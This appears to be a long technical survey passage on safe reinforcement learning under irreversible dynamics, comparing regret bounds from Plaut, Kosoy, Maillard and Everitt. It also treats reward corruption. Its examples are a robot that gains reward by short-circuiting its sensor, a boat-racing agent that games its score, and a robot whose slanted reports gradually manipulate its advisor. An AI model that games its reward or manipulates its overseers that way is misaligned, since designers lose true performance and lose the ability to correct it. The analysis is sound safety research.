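Suppose inputs are spot sizes, r is 0.2 mm, and the agent has a record of the doctor ignoring a 3 mm spot and treating a 6 mm spot. The agent now sees a 3.1 mm spot. If it draws a policy with a threshold of 5 mm, it proposes ignoring the spot. The doctor ignored a spot only 0.1 mm smaller, which is within r, so the agent ignores the new spot without a query. If it instead draws a policy with a threshold of 2.5 mm, it proposes treating the spot. The nearest size the doctor treated is 2.9 mm larger, which is more than r, so the agent queries.

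An agent that compared only the inputs would have considered the 3.1 mm spot familiar in both cases and treated it in the second. Because the action must match too, every step the agent takes alone has a nearby precedent.

This algorithm is for two actions. With more than two, the agent runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action to predict whether the advisor would take it. The agent acts alone only if no copy asks for help and at least one predicts that the advisor would take its action. This multiplies the bounds on regret and queries by the number of actions.

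### Why mistakes are few and cheap

The bound on regret is the number of mistakes times the payoff lost to each one. The check for familiarity limits this loss. If the agent takes an action alone, the advisor had already taken the same action for some input within distance r. By local generalization, the agent's payoff is then at most Lr below the advisor's.

The random queries keep the number of mistakes low. Each one reveals the advisor's action, which immediately shows whether each listed policy would have been wrong. With a horizon of one million and one-dimensional inputs, the algorithm makes about 100,000 random queries and lowers a policy's weight by about 0.7 per cent for each mistake they reveal. A policy that disagrees with the advisor on 1 per cent of inputs is wrong on about 1,000 of these queries, so its weight falls to less than a thousandth of its starting value.

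For a list of M policies, Plaut and colleagues use a bound by Matteo Russo and colleagues. It limits the expected number of wrong proposals to (ln M)/p², plus the number that the best policy on the list would make. With p = 1/√(εT), the first part is εT × ln M. The best policy on the list may differ slightly from the advisor's, but in the smooth case this adds at most εT/σ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, there are therefore about εT wrong proposals. Each costs at most L × ε^(1/n), so the total regret is of order

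εT × ε^(1/n) = T × ε^(1+1/n).

The agent must also keep its number of queries sublinear. It makes about pT = √(T/ε) queries at random and the rest when an input is unfamiliar. If the proposal was wrong, the query counts towards the εT wrong proposals. If it was right, the new input must be more than r away from every recorded input with the same action, since the agent would otherwise have acted alone. In n dimensions, the number of points that can fit in a bounded region while staying that far apart is at most of order 1/rⁿ = 1/ε, multiplied by the nth power of the region's diameter.

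A smaller ε makes mistakes both rarer and cheaper, but it requires more queries of both kinds.

### What the rates amount to at a million steps

Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)). Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is then T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The regret goes to zero and the number of queries is sublinear in every dimension, but the exponents get worse as n grows. The 2026 journal version of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses the fact that the policy class contains the advisor's own policy, which always predicts the advisor correctly. The bound on wrong proposals then grows with 1/p instead of 1/p², so fewer random queries are needed. The table gives the leading powers of T at one million steps, with L and the diameter of the input space set to 1.

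| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within which an input is familiar | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 2 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Agent's chance of survival, relative to the advisor's | 99% | 60% |
| Queries | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Regret, 2026 algorithm | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Queries, 2026 algorithm | 32,000 | 530,000 |

In dimension 1, the agent asks the advisor on about a tenth of its steps and is nearly as safe as the advisor. In dimension 10, it asks on most steps and may still be much less safe. Halving the distance between recorded inputs takes about twice as many inputs in dimension 1, but about 1,000 times as many in dimension 10, so there the algorithm has to treat inputs as familiar even when they are more than a quarter of the diameter apart. Reducing the leading term of the regret to 0.01 in dimension 10 would take a horizon of 10⁴² steps.

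Even the figures for dimension 1 are too optimistic because they leave out the logarithms. For threshold policies and uniform inputs, the list has up to 410,000 policies, and the logarithm of that number is about 13. Including it raises the bound on wrong proposals from 100 to about 1,400 and the bound on regret from 0.01 to about 0.14. As with Kosoy's theorem, these are upper bounds, and an agent may do much better in a particular environment.

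Here n is the dimension of the representation in which local generalization holds, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels in an X-ray. If ten measurements are enough to describe the danger, n is 10. Reducing them to two would lower the regret at a million steps from 0.52 to 0.06, a larger improvement than keeping all ten and making the horizon a thousand times longer.

Computation is another obstacle. At each step the agent has to go through its whole list of policies, which can have up to (41/ε)^d members, where d is the VC dimension. With ε = 0.0001, the maximum is 410,000 for d = 1 and about 7 × 10¹⁶ for d = 3. Faster methods exist for ordinary learning with smooth inputs, and Plaut and colleagues are optimistic about adapting them. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one doesn't have to calculate probabilities over environments, but in this form the algorithm isn't practical for complicated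 policies either.

### What goes wrong without local generalization

A simple policy class is not enough without local generalization. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues again divide the range from 0 to 1 into f sections and draw the inputs uniformly. This time the advisor takes action 1 in one secret section and action 0 everywhere else. Any departure from the advisor's choice always causes a catastrophe. The policies are intervals, so their VC dimension is only 2, and the inputs are as smooth as possible.

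In the earlier example with a million steps, 1,000 queries and 31,623 sections, the queries have at most about a 3 per cent chance of reaching the secret section, but about 32 inputs will fall into it. If the agent takes action 0 for any of them, it causes a catastrophe. If it tries action 1 in a section where it hasn't queried, that section is almost certainly the wrong one. The agent fails with a probability of about 97 per cent, even though the advisor is always safe. That probability approaches 100 per cent as the horizon grows.

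This problem is easy by the usual standard of online learning. An agent that always takes action 0 is wrong on about 32 steps out of a million, an average regret of 0.00003. This small number of errors is harmless only if each error does little damage, and in the positive theorem, local generalization keeps that damage small.

Plaut and colleagues summarize their result this way: if an agent can ask for help, a policy class that is learnable without catastrophic risk is also learnable with it. The result also depends heavily on the further assumption, as the secret section shows. In many dangerous systems, a small change in the situation can make a safe action fatal, and the guarantee then holds only if the distance measure already separates the two situations.

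### Inputs chosen to defeat the learner

It is unknown whether finite VC dimension would be enough if an adversary could choose every input freely. In ordinary prediction, a learner that may decline to answer still cannot learn even intervals on a line when the inputs are fully adversarial, according to *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026).

Local generalization makes intervals manageable, because the adversary's best strategy is to present inputs close to the boundary, where the wrong action does little harm. Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for one-dimensional inputs and policies that switch actions only a limited number of times. It divides the range into small buckets, queries the first time an input falls in a bucket, and repeats the answer for later inputs in that bucket. After a bucket has been used for a set number of steps, the algorithm splits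 it in half and queries again if a half has no recorded answer.

For a horizon of one million, the agent can use buckets 1/31,623 long and split each one after about 32 steps. Only a bucket that contains a boundary can produce mistakes. With L = 1, the agent loses at most about 0.001 in total over those 32 steps. If the adversary keeps presenting inputs near the boundary, the bucket splits and the maximum loss over the next 32 steps is half as much, then a quarter, and so on. The total loss for each boundary is at most about 0.002, or 0.004 for the two ends of an interval. The agent makes at most about 158,000 queries.

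This argument requires few boundaries, a condition that is easy to state on a line but not for every class of finite VC dimension. A similar problem arises when an adversary inserts inputs into an otherwise random sequence and the learner can abstain. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gives an algorithm that handles some structured classes, including linear classifiers, even when the adversary reacts to the learner's earlier choices. It is still unknown whether any algorithm can do this for every class of finite VC dimension, with both errors and abstentions growing at a clearly sublinear rate.

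## Earning high reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

An agent can avoid every catastrophe and still be useless, like a self-driving car that never leaves the garage. Plaut and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with the open question of whether an agent in an irreversible environment, with one attempt and no discounting, can keep both its regret and its number of queries sublinear.

Plaut and colleagues answered yes, under some assumptions, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. In this paper, the agent's actions affect which states it reaches. Regret compares two separate runs of T steps from the same starting state, one by the advisor and one by the agent. If the advisor goes to Heaven in the "Heaven or Hell" problem and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. As before, the agent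 sees no rewards and learns only from queries.

The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns any algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. The chain starts with a learner that only predicts the advisor's actions and sees the right answer after every prediction.

### Learning from a sample of answers

The first reduction lets the learner work without most of the advisor's answers. At each step, the new learner makes a prediction and then queries the advisor with probability k/T, which gives about k queries over T steps. It ignores every step without a query, so it learns as if it had full feedback over a run of about k steps.

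The new learner makes more mistakes than the original. If the original makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new one makes at most (T/k) × R(k) in T steps. The learner queries at random and predicts before it sees the answer, so the queried steps are a fair sample, and each mistake in it represents T/k mistakes overall. With 32,000 queries in a million steps, 10 mistakes in the sample correspond to about 313 in the whole run.

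R(k) therefore has to be very small. Typical bounds in online learning are of order √k, which would give T/√k mistakes. In two or more dimensions, no choice of settings would then keep both the final regret and the number of queries sublinear. Plaut and colleagues get a better bound by assuming that the policy class contains the advisor's policy. The learner then makes at most d mistakes if the class has Littlestone dimension d, and on the order of d ln T + 1/σ mistakes if the class has VC dimension d and the states are σ-smooth.

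Because one policy in the class is always right, the learner can penalize errors heavily. It lowers a policy's weight by 63 per cent for each mistake that a query reveals, whereas the 2024 algorithm lowered it by about 0.7 per cent at a horizon of a million steps.

### Making each mistake cheap

The second reduction adds the familiarity test from the 2024 paper, with r again as the distance within which a state counts as familiar. The test now works with any learner that satisfies the conditions, not just Hedge.

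When the advisor's action replaces a proposal, the agent still gives the learner a history in which that proposal was taken. The learner then behaves exactly as it would have without the test, so its guarantee still holds.

The agent's total shortfall is the sum of the advisor's payoffs minus the sum of the agent's, both for the states the agent visits. If the learner makes M wrong proposals, each lowers the payoff by at most Lr, as before, so the total shortfall is at most LrM. Using sums instead of products also removes the earlier requirement that payoffs stay above a positive minimum.

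This reduction requires extra queries in unfamiliar states. Their number is at most of order M + A × (D/r)ⁿ, where A is the number of actions, D is the diameter of the set of visited states and n is the dimension.

### From safety to reward

The third reduction does not change the algorithm. If an agent's total shortfall is at most R for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, then the agent's regret is at most (T + 1) × R, as long as the transitions and rewards also satisfy local generalization.

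A result about safety can imply high reward because it holds for every payoff function. If the payoff is the probability of not crashing, the car in the garage has no shortfall. But the payoff could also be the probability that the car will be on the road a minute later, and by that measure the same car does very badly. The bound covers both payoffs because the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on either.

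To bound the regret, Plaut and colleagues add and subtract the reward that the advisor would have earned in the agent's states. This splits regret into two parts:

- **State-based regret** is the advisor's reward on its own path minus the reward its policy would earn in the states the agent visits.
- **Action-based regret** is the reward the advisor's policy would earn in the agent's states minus the reward the agent actually earns there.

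In "Heaven or Hell", an agent that goes to Hell has a state-based regret of T − 1. Its action-based regret is zero, because all actions in Hell are equally bad. An agent that sometimes honks for no reason but otherwise drives like the advisor has only action-based regret.

Action-based regret is at most M, because the agent loses at most 1 each time it departs from the advisor's policy, and it does so at most M times. With this bound, the rewards no longer need to satisfy local generalization.

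For state-based regret, the proof starts with an arbitrary set of states for each step. The payoff is the probability that the next state is in that step's set, and the total shortfall for this payoff is at most R. Adding up the differences from step to step shows that, at any moment, the agent's probability of being in a given set of states is within R of the advisor's. If R is 0.03 and the advisor would be at the office by nine with probability 0.95, the agent will be there with probability at least 0.92. Being in a different state lowers the reward by at most 1 per step, so the expected loss is at most R per step and TR over T steps.

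TR is sublinear because R shrinks as the horizon T grows. In dimension 1, R is about T^(−1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms, so it falls from 0.032 at a million steps to 0.01 at 100 million. The bound on total regret rises from 32,000 to a million over that range, but the bound on average regret per step is R, which falls. If R stayed at 0.032 for every horizon, total regret could grow in proportion to T.

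By the same argument, the agent can't do much better than the advisor either, because its distribution over states stays close to the advisor's and it rarely departs from the advisor's actions. If the advisor earns half of the available reward, the agent's average reward also approaches half.

### A stricter form of local generalization

The third reduction requires local generalization for the transition rule. If the agent in state s takes the advisor's action for s′ instead of the advisor's action for s, the probability of each set of next states may change by at most L times the distance between s and s′.

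This assumption is much stricter than requiring the two actions to be about equally safe. Suppose a branch lies in the road ahead, and the advisor passes it on the left if it is slightly right of centre and on the right if it is slightly left of centre. When the branch is almost exactly in the centre, both actions are safe, so the assumption in the 2024 paper can hold. But the two actions put the car in different places, so the probability of being on the left a second later changes from 1 to 0 between two nearly identical states. This violates the new assumption for any L.

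A representation could place the two situations far apart, as with the 3 mm threshold in the X-ray example, but only if its distances reflected which side the advisor would choose, which is what the agent is trying to learn. The problem comes from the proof method, which compares distributions of states rather than their long-run values. An agent that passes on the other side loses nothing, yet the proof treats it as having left the advisor's path completely.

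The smoothness condition also becomes a condition on the environment. For policy classes of finite VC dimension, the distribution of the next state must be smooth relative to some fixed baseline distribution. This rules out a car that moves through a continuous space with perfect precision, but permits a trap consisting of a single state if the baseline gives that state a probability of at least σ. Policy classes of finite Littlestone dimension do not need this condition.

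### The rate at a million steps

Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1)). Apart from constants and logarithms, both the regret and the number of queries are then at most

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The table shows how the three reductions lead to this rate at a horizon of one million, with L and the diameter set to 1.

| Quantity | Power of T | Dimension 1 | Dimension 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
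| Random queries | (2n+1)/(2n+2) | 32,000 | 530,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 1/(2n+2) | 32 | 2 |
| Distance within which a state is familiar | −1/(n+1) | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Queries in unfamiliar states | n/(n+1) | 1,000 | 280,000 |
| Total shortfall in payoff | −1/(2n+2) | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Regret | (2n+1)/(2n+2) | 32,000 | 530,000 |

In dimension 1, the agent loses about 3 per cent of the maximum reward and queries the advisor on about 3 per cent of its steps. In dimension 10, both figures are above 50 per cent. Reducing the leading term of the average regret to 0.1 requires a horizon of 10,000 steps in dimension 1 and 10²² steps in dimension 10.

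For threshold policies in dimension 1 with σ = 0.1, the algorithm's list can contain up to 41 million policies, and the logarithms in the regret bound raise it from 32,000 to nearly 900,000 at a million steps. Since regret can't exceed a million, the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this horizon, although a real agent might do far better.

The three reductions allow a smaller exponent. With k = T^(2n/(2n+1)) and r = T^(−2/(2n+1)), there are about T/k = T^(1/(2n+1)) wrong proposals. Multiplying this number by r and T gives a regret of order T^(2n/(2n+1)), and the number of queries is of the same order. At a million steps, T^(2n/(2n+1)) is 10,000 in dimension 1 instead of 32,000, but still about 520,000 in dimension 10.

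Irreversibility doesn't seem to cause the poor rate in high dimensions. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) in 2012 for environments with infinitely many states where every mistake is recoverable. In both cases, the agent has to gather information throughout an n-dimensional space.

### Three guarantees compared

Kosoy's 2019 paper and *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) had already used outside help to bound regret in irreversible environments. In *Active Roll-outs*, the agent chooses a policy itself rather than asking what an advisor would do. It then requests a rollout, which shows what happens when that policy runs from the current state. In "Heaven or Hell", a one-step rollout of either action would show which one leads to heaven.

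Supplying rollouts requires different knowledge from recommending an action. A surgeon can say which cut to make without being able to predict the result of every other cut. Whoever supplies rollouts needs an accurate simulator or a way to try a policy without lasting consequences.

In a large class of irreversible environments, Maillard and colleagues prove a bound of order √T on what they call active regret over T steps, using only about ln T steps of rollouts. Ignoring constants, a million steps would give a regret bound of 1,000 and about 14 steps of rollouts. They also report that their agent outperforms standard algorithms in small grid worlds. But the bounds depend on a quantity γ*, which roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues object that in the worst case this makes both the regret and the number of rollouts linear in T.

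The table compares the three guarantees. The figures are for a horizon of one million and leave out constants and logarithms.

| | Kosoy | Maillard and colleagues | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Finitely many | Finitely many | Infinitely many allowed |
| Help | The advisor acts | Rollouts of the agent's chosen policy | The advisor shows its action |
| Measure of success | Reward of the best policy | Active regret | Reward of the advisor |
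| What the bound depends on | Number of hypotheses, how often the advisor acts optimally, cost of recoverable errors | Number of states, γ* | Dimension, L, complexity of the policy class |
| Regret | 32,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 in dimension 1; 530,000 in dimension 10 |
| Requests for help | 32 delegations | 14 rollout steps | 32,000 queries in dimension 1; 530,000 in dimension 10 |

Ignoring constants, Kosoy's agent has the same regret as the Berkeley agent in dimension 1, though measured against a higher standard, and asks for help a thousand times less often. But even with only ten hypotheses, including the constants makes Kosoy's bound uninformative at this horizon. The bound also requires her conditions on the advisor and the list of hypotheses to hold.

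Kosoy's regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses rather than states, so Plaut and colleagues are wrong to write that both earlier bounds grow linearly with the number of states.

They also describe their result as possibly the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets. The word "unbounded" makes this claim hold against these two papers, which both assume finitely many states. In the conclusion, they drop that qualification and call the result "the first no-regret guarantee for multichain MDPs", where "multichain" refers to irreversible environments. That is too broad, because Kosoy had already proved that average regret goes to zero in such environments when rewards are discounted and the list of hypotheses is finite.

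### Learning without an advisor

Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded advisor decisions before it starts, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with its own queries. No follow-up appears to have worked out the details of this idea yet or given a better rate for the same problem.

One follow-up, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), removes the advisor. Its agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step, the agent can commit to that policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while committing gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The agent sees the reward, with some noise, only when it commits.

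The agent measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a reference point where committing is known to be beneficial. The expected reward for committing can change by at most L per unit of distance, so committing on a moderately unfamiliar input can do only moderate damage. The agent always abstains beyond a distance of ln T. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cells and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful.

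At a million steps in dimension 1, the limit is about 14 and there are roughly 2,800 cells. With L = 1, an error loses the agent at most about 15 steps' reward, which is small enough that the agent can learn from the error. The advisor-based theory leaves out this kind of learning, in which someone who survives food poisoning, for example, may handle food more carefully afterwards.

If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the regret is of order

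T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability that an input lies beyond ln T).

The first power is 10,000 at a million steps in dimension 1, but the logarithms multiply it by about 190, which gives a bound of 1.9 million. An agent that always abstained would do better than this bound, because it could lose at most a million.

Some caution is necessary in this setting. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. They also prove that no agent can achieve sublinear regret if every input lies at distance T. Committing might then earn 1 each time or lose about LT at once, and the agent can't find out which without committing.

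The model also has no traps, because the agent's actions don't affect later inputs. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 steps but is minor in a run of a million.

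## Guarding against corrupted rewards and corrupted states

Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor because it observes its own rewards, but this helps only if those rewards measure what its designer wants. Suppose a household robot earns 0.8 per step for cleaning, and standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1 whatever the robot does. The robot is useless in the shower, but if it treats the sensor's reading as its true reward, it will go there and stay.

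The shower example comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They also cite a real case in which an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but lost every race.

The advisor can become unreliable too. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions that the channel carrying the advisor's answers could be sabotaged, or the advisor could be manipulated or replaced. A corrupt state is one in which the agent can no longer trust the reward signal, the advisor, or both.

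The theorem from the earlier sections doesn't apply to the shower example because it requires an ε-sane advisor. Stepping into the shower is the only long-run optimal action according to the sensor's readings, so an advisor who sensibly never does so is not ε-sane.

### Why readings alone cannot reveal the true reward

Everitt and colleagues give each state a true reward and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. This function leaves the reward unchanged in uncorrupt states and turns every true reward into 1 in the shower. They calculate regret from the true reward only.

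Everitt and colleagues prove that if every combination of true rewards and corruption functions is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards.

For example, suppose the sensor reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. In one world both readings are correct, and in another they are reversed. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. Over T steps it therefore earns at most T/2 in one of them, although staying in the right room would earn nearly T. The agent never learns which world it is in, even if it can move freely between the rooms forever, whereas in the two-environment problem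 with a trap it learned this one step too late.

Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct sets of environments in which the agent can reach every state at any time, at most two states are corrupt, and most states have a fairly high true reward. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, or 0.99 when n is 100. A Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. It eventually settles on the state whose observed reward looks most promising, but an environment in which that state is corrupt could have produced the same observations.

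### Learning about a state from somewhere else

An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a false reading. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn about a state from other states. For example, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, and the short circuit wouldn't affect the answer.

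The agent can provably learn every true reward if at most q states are corrupt and it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 1, observations from three different states are enough. For example, if the shower's reward reads 0 from the kitchen and the hall but 1 from the shower itself, the true reward is 0, because at most one of the three readings can be wrong.

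Human evaluations given in a secure laboratory can meet this condition, and so can stories, which can describe almost any state from almost any other. Watching a supervisor act is a borderline case, because an action mainly shows how the supervisor ranks states a few steps away.

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has collected reports from every state, including the corrupt ones. This is harmless if the robot can step out of the shower again, but not if entering a corrupt state means someone has permanently taken control of the advisor.

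For agents with no second source of information, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, choosing at random among the states with high readings instead of taking the highest. They tested it on a grid of 25 tiles. Four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had a reading of 1 and a true reward of 0. After a million steps, a standard learning agent had averaged a true reward of about 0.01 per step, while the best quantilising agent had averaged 0.77, with large differences between runs. But this agent visits every state before choosing, so it too needs an environment without traps.

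### An advisor who is reliable only in uncorrupt states

Kosoy's remedy is to keep the agent out of corrupt states. Her first version, for agents that don't see rewards, required the advisor to behave as if the agent would do as badly as possible once corruption had occurred. She considered this requirement much too strong in general, because by then the agent might have learned enough to manage without the advisor.

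In October 2017, Kosoy defined a locally ε-sane advisor for agents that do see rewards. Let U be the set of uncorrupt states. The agent must start in U, and four conditions must hold in every state of U:

1. **Containment:** no action that the advisor might take has any chance of leading out of U.
2. **Safety:** the advisor takes only actions that preserve long-run value.
3. **Competence:** the advisor takes some nearly optimal action with probability above ε.
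4. **Sufficiency:** some nearly optimal action is certain to lead to a state in U.

Outside U, the advisor may do anything. "Nearly optimal" is stricter in the sufficiency condition than in the competence condition. With a horizon of H, the loss from taking the action once can be at most about 1/H² of one step's reward, rather than 1/H.

In the robot example, U contains every state except the shower. An advisor is locally ε-sane for any ε below 0.1 if they clean well 10 per cent of the time, tidy slowly the other 90 per cent, and never step into the shower.

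The containment condition is stricter than the rule about traps, which allows unavoidable risks. A locally sane advisor is not allowed to take an action with a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the reward signal, even if every alternative is worse.

The conditions also exclude tasks in which the best plan passes through a corrupt state. Suppose a repair would let the robot earn 0.9 per step instead of 0.8, but its sensor gives false readings during the repair. The competence condition requires the advisor to start the repair with probability above ε, but the containment condition forbids starting it. No advisor can satisfy both, so the theorem doesn't cover this robot.

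### Treating corruption as a trap

With a locally sane advisor, the agent can use the ordinary algorithm on modified hypotheses. In each hypothesis, the designer replaces all the corrupt states with a single artificial trap, a state that gives no reward and has no exit.

The proof that this works has three steps:

1. The sufficiency condition lets a policy stay in U forever and still earn almost the maximum. Removing the corrupt states therefore hardly changes the best attainable value, and the advisor is ε-sane in the modified environment.
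2. The ordinary theorem then bounds the agent's normalized regret in the modified environment by a constant times H^(−1/4).
3. The agent earns at least as much true reward in the real environment as in the modified one, where it earns nothing after becoming corrupted.

The regret in the real environment is therefore at most of order H^(−1/4) + 1/H. At a horizon of 10,000, ignoring constants, that is 0.1 + 0.0001, so protection against corruption adds almost nothing to the bound.

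The agent doesn't need to recognize a false reading, because the advisor never steps into the shower under the true hypothesis. Stepping into the shower therefore fails the safety test as long as the agent holds that hypothesis.

The regret bound limits the risk of corruption but doesn't eliminate it, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis. MIRI therefore overstated the result when it said that, under certain assumptions, nobody ever tampers with the agent's reward or advice channel. Suppose the best policy earns 0.8 at every step and no uncorrupt state gives a higher reward. An agent that becomes corrupted within the first H steps then loses at least 0.8/e, or about 0.29, in normalized reward in the modified environment. If its regret there is 0.01, the probability of corruption within those H steps is at most about 3.4 per cent.

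The choice of reward scale also matters. In the proof, a corrupted agent earns 0, the lowest possible reward, but a corrupted robot might wreck the house, which is much worse than standing idle. If 0 stands for wrecking the house, standing idle might score 0.9 and cleaning well 0.95. A robot could then have a normalized regret of only 0.05 without ever cleaning.

### Why the hypotheses must agree about trusted rewards

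Kosoy's theorem also requires that if two hypotheses both classify a state as uncorrupt, they assign it the same reward. A hypothesis can therefore imply that a reward reading is wrong only if it classifies the state as corrupt, in which case it must also imply that the advisor never enters that state.

Suppose the sensor reads 0.8 for cleaning and 1 in the shower, and the robot can always leave the shower. Hypothesis 1 is that both readings are correct. Hypothesis 2 is that the shower is worth nothing. The theorem allows only one of the two versions of hypothesis 2 in the table:

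| | True reward in the shower | Is the shower corrupt? | How often the advisor chooses the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 1 | No | 10% |
| Hypothesis 2, allowed | 0 | Yes | Never |
| Hypothesis 2, not allowed | 0 | No | 10% |

In every row, the advisor cleans the rest of the time.

With the allowed version, the advisor's behaviour is evidence about the shower. When the agent draws hypothesis 1, it would use the shower, but it delegates because the advisor would never do so under hypothesis 2. If the advisor chooses the shower, the agent rules out hypothesis 2. Each time the advisor cleans instead, the odds of hypothesis 1 fall by a tenth. If the agent starts with equal beliefs, its belief in hypothesis 1 is below 1 per cent after 44 delegations in which the advisor cleans.

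In the other version, the agent can't observe anything that distinguishes the hypotheses. Both actions pass the safety test, so the agent never delegates, and it spends about half its time in the shower. If hypothesis 2 is true, it loses 0.4 per step, or 4,000 over 10,000 steps. No other rule can solve the problem, because an agent that spends a fraction p of its time in the shower loses 0.2(1 − p) per step under hypothesis 1 and 0.8p under hypothesis 2, so it loses at least 0.16 per step under one of them.

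These conditions let Kosoy's theorem avoid the impossibility result of Everitt and colleagues. In their mirror world, every reading can be false, including the one in the starting state. Kosoy assumes that the agent starts in an uncorrupt state and that the advisor's behaviour never leads out of the uncorrupt region. The designer still has to list the ways corruption might occur, and the theorem gives no protection if the list omits the true one.

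### Can a learner exclude an early disaster?

The 2019 post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that no value-learning agent can be certain to remain safe for its whole lifetime. An agent that can learn almost any set of human values could, given the right observations, conclude that people would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, so they have a positive probability of producing those observations. The argument doesn't rule out safety in the long run, because the fraction of flipped bits settles at a low level that a competent learner should be able to handle.

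Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is "safe not just asymptotically", provided that the advisor never enters a trap or a corrupt state and sometimes takes the optimal action. Her theorem covers early disasters because regret includes everything the agent loses after one, so a small regret means that an early disaster is unlikely.

But the theorem doesn't reduce the probability to zero, and the post's author explained in the comments that the claim was only that the risk is greater than zero, so the two positions are compatible. Another commenter made a similar point, objecting to the title because the post shows only that stronger guarantees are missing. This commenter suggested that one could bound the probability of poor performance by a given time, at least in Markov decision processes.

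Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover bit flips caused by cosmic rays. If a bit flip can corrupt the reward channel whatever the agent does, no action is certain to keep the agent in U. With a one-in-a-billion chance at each step, the risk of corruption is 0.1 per cent over a million steps and 63 per cent over a billion. The agent can't lower this risk by being cautious, so the designer has to reduce it with better hardware.

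For environments more general than finite Markov decision processes, Kosoy suggested assuming that, catastrophes aside, the advisor never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take too long. A commenter objected that in the real world getting back is usually impossible. Kosoy answered that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption and the guarantee would both hold approximately. Someone who throws away an old newspaper can never restore the world exactly, but normally loses almost nothing. This defence depends on the advisor recognizing the few actions that do have important irreversible consequences.

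Michael Cohen objected, as discussed earlier, that Kosoy's 2017 result covers only environments in which the agent can always return to any state. The proof about corruption includes the step Cohen questioned, and in that proof Kosoy deliberately adds a state with no exit. If Cohen were right, Kosoy could not have used the result here.

### Manipulation that happens gradually

Kosoy's definition treats every state as either corrupt or uncorrupt, but real manipulation can be gradual. Suppose an advisor relies on the robot for news about the household, and each week the robot's reports make its own plans look slightly better. The advisor's chance of approving a harmful plan starts at one in a million and doubles every week. After 10 weeks the chance is still only about one in a thousand and the advisor seems as reliable as before, but after 20 weeks approval is practically certain.

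The right boundary for U is unclear in this example. If U includes the later weeks, the advisor violates the safety condition. If it ends earlier, the advisor's normal actions, including asking the robot for news, must not lead outside it. The agent also can't detect the change by delegating, because it would be consulting the person whose judgement has changed.

Everitt and colleagues likewise leave open what happens when the corruption function changes over time or the agent can influence it.

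Kosoy has proposed ways to make the model less rigid. For agents that don't see rewards, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (November 2017) allows partial corruption, after which the advisor meets a weaker version of the rationality condition. In its simplest example, though, corrupting the advisor still requires an action the advisor would never take.

In the 2019 discussion, Kosoy suggested limiting how far the agent's behaviour may differ from the advisor's. If the advisor loses long-run value only slowly, an agent that stays close enough to the advisor's behaviour should also lose it slowly. For example, if the advisor's behaviour leads to corruption with probability 0.001 over some period, and the agent is never more than ten times as likely as the advisor to produce any particular course of events, the agent's probability of corruption is at most 0.01. She expected this approach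 to cover gradual drift in the advisor's values, but presented it as future work rather than a theorem.

Such a limit works only if the agent knows how the advisor behaves. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that keeping an agent close to a learned Bayesian model of a trusted policy doesn't reliably prevent bad behaviour. In the example, if the agent's model gives corruption a probability of 0.05 instead of the true 0.001, the same factor of ten lets the agent become corrupted half the time.

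## Removing a danger the advisor cannot remove alone

An agent can avoid most of the traps and corrupt states described so far by never taking the actions that lead to them, but other dangers get worse if nobody acts. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting every hour until someone has closed three valves, which takes three hours. Each hour spent on anything else lowers the chance of saving the dam by 0.1 per cent, and no later action can make up for this.

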